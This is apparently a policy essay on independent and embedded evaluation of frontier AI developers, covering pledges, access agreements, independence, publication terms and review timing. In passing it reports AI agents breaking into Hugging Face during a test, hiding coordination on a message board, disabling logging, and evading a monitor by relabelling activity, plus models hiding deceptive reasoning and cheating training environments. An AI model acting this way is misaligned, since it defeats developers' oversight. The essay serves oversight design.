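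The two models differ because they let companies respond to information in different ways. In the 2013 model, a team that learns a rival is close can only cut its own safety. In the 2026 model, a company that sees a rival speed up can speed up too, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason not to speed up in the first place. Real companies can react to each other, so the newer model seems more realistic on this point. But being able to see what rivals are doing only helps if the companies stand to lose enough from a disaster. Otherwise, they race anyway.

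A company can let an evaluator privately look for holes in its monitor without agreeing to let the evaluator tell competitors about its research progress.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players could develop faster by taking risks that might hurt them personally. Their position in the race and their rivals' behaviour affected how they played. Once the researchers accounted for these, players' general attitude to risk didn't significantly predict their later choices. Players took fewer risks when the personal danger was high, though some still took them. We can't infer from a game how a board of directors would behave, but the results suggest that hiring cautious people may not be enough to stop a company from taking risks when it is losing.

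### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a choice between cooperating and not cooperating, with a payoff for each combination. The decision to share safety findings can be analyzed the same way. Suppose two companies get 8 each if both share, because each learns from the other's failures, and 3 each if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 1 and its rival gets 9, because the rival learns from the shared failures while appearing to have none of its own. Whatever the other company does, each company does better by keeping quiet (9 rather than 8, or 3 rather than 1), so both keep quiet and get 3.

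Suppose customers begin to distrust silent companies, and the 9 falls to 7. Sharing is then worthwhile for a company that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will share too. If a company that shares alone gets 2 instead of 1, perhaps because reviewers wait for the repairs before they publish, a company needs to be only a little more than half sure. These numbers are made up, but they show that fairly small changes can make sharing worthwhile.

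Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company expects the other to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting another's cooperation.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

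Sharing safety information is risky for AI companies that compete closely, because a small gain in speed can change who is in front. Trust is easier to improve than this competitive pressure, because companies deal with each other repeatedly and can start with something small and see what happens. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public, which limited what either could lose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also expressed general support, which commits them to much less than a promise would.

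Promises like these are hard to check. Askell and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that a company can break one without meaning to. A company that believes its monitoring works will tell its rivals so, whether or not it does. An independent reviewer who has tested the monitoring can give them better evidence.

Other industries have had mixed results with self-regulation. The US nuclear industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and spreads good practice. People generally consider the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, less successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that the difference may be that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real penalties. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies' voluntary promises will be enough by themselves.

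They also don't think companies should publish everything. Some systems are easy to misuse, some data is private, and full transparency doesn't always make a company accountable.

### Secret development of human-level AI

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that secrecy about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much more dangerous than other kinds. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that frontier abilities typically exist for three to nine months before the public hears about them. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, while they used the system to build more powerful ones. They would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and a government shutdown.

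In that case, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was misaligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo pointed out that some misaligned systems would try to hide the problem. If such a system were more capable than its developers and had access to everything, the developers might not be able to correct their mistake. He thought this group would most likely end up with a misaligned system that it believed was safe. If the group did succeed in aligning the system, its members would have enormous power over everyone else.

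One objection to openness is that it makes rivals race harder, and the winner may be whoever cuts the most corners. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. The Soviet Union likewise found out about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

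His reply works better for governments than for companies. A small competitor has no spy service, so it might learn a lot from a public announcement. Companies also don't always go as fast as they can. OpenAI, for example, stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. If rivals could be moving faster, news of a breakthrough could make them speed up. But even if the objection is right, it applies to telling rivals, while Kokotajlo's main worry is that too few people would be looking for mistakes. Bringing in more outside researchers confidentially would partly address that worry.

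Kokotajlo wants more than this. He would have each company:

- publish its best internal test scores once its models reach a set score on certain benchmarks
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally
- publish its argument that the models are safe, and keep it up to date
- let employees criticise that argument in public without approval

He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, though he thinks people exaggerate this drawback. He is less confident in these measures than in the argument behind them.

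### Proposals to open up the research

In 2026 his group went further with Plan A, a proposed deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. The group's preferred version includes "total research transparency". Almost anything a company's researchers can see, such as training code and experimental results, would be public, though the model weights would stay secret. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the same models.

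Companies would gain less from risky research if rivals could copy the results at once. For example, a company might be able to improve its model by letting it reason in a form that people can't read, which would make the model harder to monitor. The company would have less reason to accept that danger if the improvement gave it no lead over its rivals.

A METR employee who ran the Frontier Risk Report supports the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence, based on that work. METR had to explain in advance why each fact it wanted to publish mattered for misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had told them. When they could finally talk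 to others, many new considerations came up.

Under a more limited version, "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside secure sites with American and Chinese auditors, who would publish partly redacted reports. Information would still leak, because researchers would remember what they had learned when they went home. The proposal's very rough guess is that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under total transparency and 47% under the filtered version. The guess is still about 14% if nobody could leave the sites or communicate with the outside.

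The proponents of total transparency concede that it would help secret projects elsewhere, but they think badly designed regulation is the greater danger. They also concede that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. The leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. A METR employee writing at Planned Obsolescence agrees that the plan would essentially wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China, and expects something more limited, based on outside auditing.

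No single developer can adopt Plan A, and a company that published all its research while its rivals published none would be in roughly the same position as the company that got 1 in the sharing example. Embedded assessments are the closest thing to Plan A that a company can start on its own.

### What pushes companies to open up

Incidents are expensive. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in had temporarily slowed its model development and that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The saving from outside testing is harder to see for a company that hasn't had an incident yet, because it has no bill of its own to compare with the price of a few weeks of testing.

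Customers would usually pay less for a product they thought was unsafe, but they can't inspect an AI system themselves. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting to see which systems fail is a poor strategy if the failure might be irreversible. A credible review lets a careful company show customers that it is careful, but only if they can tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

Employees also care about safety, and companies need to keep them. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Signing a statement is easier than resigning, but managers who depend on these employees have some reason to listen.

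The threat of regulation can also make companies cooperate, because they may hope to avoid it by regulating themselves. The threat is weaker for AI than for nuclear power, since an AI company can move to another country more easily than a power station can. Some companies want regulation, though. In 2018, Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition, including rules that would make every company invest in safeguards. Without such rules, a company that builds safeguards has to pay for something its competitors can skip.

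The same applies to outside reviews. Suppose the law required both of the companies with ten flaws to have a review, and the reviewers found six flaws at each. A customer who searched the news would no longer have a reason to prefer the company that had refused a review.

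## Terms of access and independence

Many of the fears that lead companies to refuse a review are about where their information will go, and a written agreement can settle much of that in advance. Companies have usually negotiated each agreement separately, and Brundage and colleagues complain that the public rarely sees the terms. This changed somewhat in autumn 2026, when the heads of two companies made public promises that anyone could compare with the agreements the companies then signed.

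### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators. He thought they were key to verifying that AI developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned that a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

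"Employee-like" is a loose standard, because two employees of the same company may have very different access. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, plus anything else the evaluators ask for, unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. By this standard, a developer could probably keep customers' data private and still honour the pledge, since its risk assessors can mostly work without that data. But it couldn't stop evaluators from talking to most of the staff unless its own risk assessors worked under the same rule.

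### The agreements so far

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture six days after the essay, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It announced its agreement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they run.

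| Agreement | Team and length | What it covers | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Details still open in September; investment planned over five years | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's" when announced; more limited than METR's in October | More limited than METR's in October |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can dispute this in public |
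| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, code, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | One training run first; a second assessment still under discussion | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules for embedded assessors |
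| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, then perhaps eight more in early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and approved staff | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

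These reviews are much bigger than the earlier ones. If all six Apollo researchers work full time for the four months, they will put in about 500 days of work, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation, which took three people six days.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still make redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and only METR is in it. SecureBio started in the first tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish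 afterward.

Tiered access lets a company start with a review that can't do it much harm. But a company can also leave an evaluator in the first tier forever and still advertise that it has an outside evaluator, so it helps if the agreement sets a date for deciding whether to move the evaluator up a tier.

The publication terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published. One of its sources then said Anthropic had become more open. METR published its own proposed terms the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

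### What evaluators can open

Charnock and colleagues divide access into infrastructure, documents and people. Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches any agent that turns off its own logging. An evaluator can learn from documents how the monitor is supposed to work and which alerts it has raised. If she has access to the infrastructure, she can have an agent turn off its logging and see what happens. An engineer may also tell her that the alerts go to a chat channel nobody reads at weekends. She probably wouldn't find this in a document, because nobody planned it.

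Apollo's access at OpenAI includes relevant code and datasets, results from reinforcement learning, and *checkpoints*, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad.

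That promise is valuable, but "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything interesting about how a company trains a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators see anything relevant unless the company gives a reason for refusing. OpenAI's terms instead have evaluators work from a list, and whoever writes the list has to guess beforehand what will matter. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't have guessed, since they only learned on their third visit that "PHASEONE" was an agent.

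Anthropic withholds customer data, legal advice and the architecture of the model from METR. The first two probably matter little to an assessment of misalignment, but the architecture may matter a lot, since a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. METR could look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, but it would be easier to know about the design. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies and evaluators have had disputes over this kind of information, which is valuable to competitors and relevant to risk.

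Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the evaluation team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust their colleagues' conclusions, but that is better than trusting the company's. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise or analyse material that no outsider may read. This is riskier, given how unreliable the Hugging Face investigators found their AI agents.

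Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them, even by accident. In *secure computation*, two parties run a calculation on their combined data without showing each other their own, so the developer can protect its model and the evaluator can protect its questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which this calculation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who wrote of another test that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". These methods suit tests with fixed questions, but they don't help an evaluator who wants to read the code and explore freely.

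### Talking to staff

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

When a company limits whom evaluators can interview, they can easily miss a serious flaw even if nobody tries to hide it. Suppose 400 people work on a system, five of them know about the flaw, and the company approves 20 people for interviews. Even if it picks the 20 at random, there is about a 77% chance that none of the five will be among them. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July breakdown didn't know about the agents' message board, so if they had drawn up a list of interviewees, they might well have left out the team that knew about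 it.

Having to involve OpenAI may also discourage employees from speaking. An employee with a vague worry might mention it casually to an evaluator, but not if the evaluator has to report the conversation first. Anthropic's rule is more relaxed, since its employees can tell METR what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

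Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. This seems fair, since employees can be wrong or repeat gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so in its report and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### Laptops, logs and cooling-off periods

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI accompanied each of the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic has also given METR's team its own hardware and office space.

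Evaluators also benefit, because this makes a developer's secrets harder to steal from them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

If the evaluator works on a laptop managed by the company, the company can log every file the evaluator opens. This deters copying and helps trace a leak. But if the managers under review can read the log, they can infer what the evaluator suspects and prepare an explanation. The agreement can prevent this by letting only the security team read the log, and only to investigate a suspected leak.

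A *non-disclosure agreement* forbids evaluators from sharing what they learn. To do their job, they need exceptions that let them discuss findings with named colleagues, take an urgent concern to someone senior, and describe the limits of their work in public. Too narrow a list of colleagues protects secrets but weakens the analysis, as METR found with its four-company report.

A *cooling-off period* makes an evaluator wait before taking certain jobs. Companies want it because evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. Brundage and colleagues want it to apply both to people who move from a company to an auditor and to those who move from an auditor to a company. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to review it favorably, and a former employee may be reviewing her own work or her friends' work. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods and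 disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Strict rules on working with competitors would further reduce the small number of evaluators available. Suppose 60 people are qualified, a review takes six of them four months, and each must then wait a year before reviewing a competitor. If they switch companies after every review, each works four months in every 16, so on average only 15 are available, enough for two teams instead of ten. The wait matters less if evaluators stay with one company for years, but then they may become too friendly with its staff. Barring evaluators from taking jobs at a competitor, while still letting them review it, protects most of the same secrets and keeps more evaluators at work.

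### What the public gets to read

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose whether it had done so, although they said they expected more openness in future.

The terms of a redaction matter more than its length. Suppose evaluators find that a monitor misses a fifth of planted violations because it never reads messages between agents. The company can reasonably redact the reason until it has fixed the flaw, because an attacker could use it. Readers still learn the miss rate. If the company redacts that too, readers learn nothing useful, and under the terms of the summer review they might not have known that anything was missing. Under METR's October terms with Anthropic, METR could say publicly that it disagreed with the redaction,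 as long as it didn't reveal the number.

Apollo's terms fall between these two. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Of the protections an evaluator can ask for, it is probably the easiest for a company to grant, because telling readers that information was removed does not reveal the information itself.

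Transluce has less freedom. The blogger thezvi reports that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the company's most capable models, and customers can't test them.

A developer should still see a draft, because evaluators make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. But a company can argue that almost any criticism contains a factual error. The access terms can limit this by requiring the company to send corrections in writing by a deadline and allowing the evaluator to publish any corrections it rejects.

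Reports can also go out of date quickly. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitor as it stood on and before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it during the review, and the public summary appeared three months later. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion come with its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true. For example, the conclusion that a monitor catches most planted violations might hold only until the company gives its agents a new tool. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months.

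### Concerns that the company ignores

Three months is too long to wait if agents can switch off the monitor today. An agreement therefore has to specify whom the evaluators tell first about such a flaw, how quickly that person must answer, and who hears about it next.

Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. Concerns could then be escalated to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and as a last resort to a government body. The company would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, along with a plan for adopting them, and report its progress.

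Deadlines are important at each step because a company could otherwise keep a concern "under review" until the model is in use. A week would usually be enough for the senior employee to judge an evaluator's complaint, and perhaps another week for the board. The 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff get for a severe alert would be too short.

OpenAI's November rules include a procedure for resolving disputes. The right to say publicly that a dispute exists may be the strongest protection for an evaluator who loses one.

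### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers have criticized the access OpenAI gave its assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Employees would not normally face these restrictions.

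OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams in some cases. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Any company would want to vet visitors for security, but it could use the same power to exclude critics unless the agreement limits the grounds for rejection.

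None of the four reviews checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Amodei had the same job in mind. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled external auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

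OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for checking safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI says it developed the rules with input from the assessors. It says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators, though the accord may well require less than Altman promised.

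The critics are right that the access falls short of the promise. An employee isn't limited to a list of approved colleagues, and OpenAI's risk assessors can presumably look at more than one training run. But the access is valuable for the questions it covers. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, search the records for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and experiment on saved versions of the model. A year earlier, outsiders mostly got a remote connection to a nearly finished model.

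The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues separate the depth of a review from its breadth. At level 1, auditors rely fairly heavily on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors can't yet provide levels 3 and 4.

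METR's agreement with Anthropic looks like an attempt at level 2, since it covers incidents and company practices as well as models. OpenAI's agreements cover four narrow areas in depth, but nobody is responsible for combining the results. For instance, Transluce might find that OpenAI's alignment tests are weak while METR finds little misbehaviour in the training run. A reader would want to know whether OpenAI used the same weak tests to decide that the training run was safe, and neither evaluator may have enough access to find out.

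OpenAI could settle much of this argument in its next agreements. Letting assessors talk to any employee who agrees to it would be a small concession and would remove one of the main complaints.

### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic said it does so because the work was important and urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. METR uses its own funds and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, including the investigation at OpenAI.

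On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for making them credible. The researchers' public letter lists three conditions. An evaluator should not:

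- belong to a frontier AI company or be governed by one
- have other significant commercial business with such companies
- accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings

Accenture appears to fail the second test. It agreed in 2025 to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude to help its clients adopt AI, and it sells a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. It also expects its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year. An Accenture evaluator who wrote a damning report about Claude would make her colleagues' product harder to sell, and she would know this even if nobody told her to be lenient.

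Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but the people who manage that business would still hate to lose it. Anthropic could reduce the problem by paying into a fund that somebody else controls, although that wouldn't change Accenture's other work.

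OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information, cited by thezvi. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests that it values its independence. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. That is fine for helping OpenAI fix its models, but it is a poor basis for reassuring the public.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This doesn't fully answer him, because it doesn't rule out money from investors or ordinary employees. Still, a donor's shares in Anthropic would influence METR less than a contract that Anthropic could cancel.

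Even an evaluator who takes no money depends on the developer for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and a company can choose a more lenient reviewer next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for favourable auditors, and a body to supervise the auditors. The United States set up such a body for the firms that audit company accounts, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Until AI has a similar body, readers can at least check whether an evaluator has criticised the company before and still been invited back, as METR has at Anthropic.

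### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticized the size of METR's team at Anthropic, telling Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that people with the same access as employees also have as much to read, and may spend most of their time keeping up with it. Anthropic had compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

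Judging by what one person found in three weeks, six people can still find a lot if they choose carefully what to examine. But they can't promise that the parts they didn't reach are safe. Readers would benefit if each report listed what the team examined, what it sampled and what it skipped.

Money for more evaluators seems to be arriving, mostly from an interested party. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. METR's $71 million was a lot for a non-profit, but far less than this. If this pattern continues, many new evaluators could learn the job at a firm that also sells the products they evaluate.

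Nadella's worry about a handful of organisations also applies to METR. It is embedded at Anthropic, has agreed to assess a training run at OpenAI, and has reviewed models from Google and Meta. This helps it recognise a problem at one company that it has already seen at another. But if METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it may miss it at all four companies. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable, and it would be sensible for some of them to come from organisations other than METR.

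### Terms for a small team

A university group doesn't need a dispute procedure or escorts. The four researchers with the surprising hacking result could write their agreement with an outside adviser on one page:

- The adviser sees the test results first, and the training method only if she says she needs it.
- She reads the method on the group's computer and keeps no copy.
- She may discuss it with one named colleague, and with nobody else until the group publishes.
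- If she thinks publication would be dangerous and the group disagrees, both sides explain their reasons to the head of department before anything goes online.
- The group can't say that she approved the work unless she agrees to the wording.
- If the group publishes against her advice, she may say so, without describing the method.

The last two points protect the adviser's reputation, and an experienced person may refuse to help without them. The group should also set an end date for her silence, or she might still be unable to discuss the method after others have published it. The group can start without a lawyer, though the university may want one to look at the page before anybody signs it.

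## What company policies and laws require, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the agreements of autumn 2026 voluntarily. Large developers promise outside evaluation only loosely in their safety policies. Several governments now regulate these companies, but few of their rules require outside review, and a required review may come after staff have been using the model for months.

### "As appropriate"

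Anthropic promises evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google also uses external evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to work with third parties "when available and feasible", but it may drop that phrase in its rewrite of the document.

A company could keep any of these promises without showing a model to anyone outside the company, by deciding that outside evaluation wasn't appropriate this time or that no suitable evaluator was available. The second reason will often be true while evaluators are so scarce. The promises also don't specify how early outside evaluators start or what happens if they object.

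The case for some flexibility is that a full outside review of every minor update would take up time reviewers could spend on something more dangerous, and a rigid rule might produce many superficial reviews. But a company could keep that flexibility and still publish its reason each time it went without an outside evaluation. Readers could then see whether it usually called an evaluation "not appropriate" because the update was minor or because a deadline was close.

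Anthropic does have one firmer rule. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report on the models it has in use. It must get an outside review of the report if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

Anthropic can avoid the duty by redacting less, which would be good because any outsider could then check the reasoning. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic added both powers in April (Anthropic, 2026).

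The required outside review comes after Anthropic's executives have made their decision, though. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report, along with any plans for developing or using the models. The report then goes to the board and the Trust, and outside reviewers get it within a week of that. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their objections may come as late as 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

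The models are also already in use by then. A model put into use just after a report's cut-off date might not appear in a report for seven months. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but no outsider has to check that analysis.

Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. The reviewer can find that a report was late, but isn't asked to judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

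Google has no similar rule. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes some of the April changes but complains that the policy still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### How the policies scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The policies did poorly on most criteria that involve outsiders:

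| What the policy should promise | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders vet or help design tests of ability | No company above 25% |
| Outsiders repeat those tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify safeguards against misuse | OpenAI and G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| Outsiders audit the company | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Google and Meta 10% |
| The company doesn't interfere with outsiders' findings | All twelve 0% |

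G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised a yearly external audit of whether it follows its policy. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write that policy.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company scores badly if its policy is vague, and a careless one can score well by promising a lot. According to the study, xAI, for example, broke its commitment to share its evaluation results when it released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

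Anthropic has also replaced the version of its policy that the study scored. The current policy lets reviewers of a risk report publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This permission would presumably score above 0% for non-interference, though it applies only to those reviews.

### From the first plan to the first incident

Suppose a large developer plans a new agent in January, trains it from February to April, lets its own staff use it from 1 May and releases it on 1 August.

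In January an outsider can still change almost anything, including which tasks the agent will train on and how a program will score them. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of training environments to see whether a model could cheat in them. Anthropic already reviews its environments before training, but it admits that it hasn't measured how well this works and that some flawed ones got through. If a tenth of the environments are flawed, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^30). The developer would have to show the outsider only those 30, which limits the risk because this kind of data is mainly sensitive in bulk.

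During training, an outside researcher can test saved versions of the model and may see behaviour that later disappears from view. When OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may also start to reason about deceiving its developers, then learn to leave this out of what it writes or to phrase it innocently. Someone who tests only the finished model could miss it. While training is under way, the developer can still go back to an earlier version or change the tasks.

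These tests can run during training, so they needn't delay the release. A nervous developer could start by running the outside researcher's tests itself.

Just before 1 May, the most useful things to examine are the agent's permissions and the system that will monitor it. In METR's test at Anthropic, one monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. If an outsider finds such a flaw on 30 April, the developer can fix it before anyone relies on the monitor, whereas by 30 June the developer would also have to search two months of activity for anything the monitor missed.

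By July the outsider can still improve the safeguards against misuse, argue for limiting who gets access, or recommend a delay. This matters most if the developer plans to let people download the weights, because it can't take them back. After an incident, an outsider can help find the cause and check the fix. This goes faster if the two sides have already agreed on the outsider's access, so they don't have to negotiate a contract while the company is trying to contain its agents.

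### Why a check before release isn't enough

If outsiders get two weeks before the August release, they start on 18 July. By then the company's staff will have used the agent for 11 weeks. With 500 copies running eight hours a day, that is over 300,000 hours of work, some of it perhaps on the code that will train the next model. The outsiders might find a serious flaw in the agent and still have no practical way to check everything it has done.

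A rule that requires outside review before release does not cover models that never reach customers. It would not have applied to most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were copies of an unreleased research model and broke in during a test.

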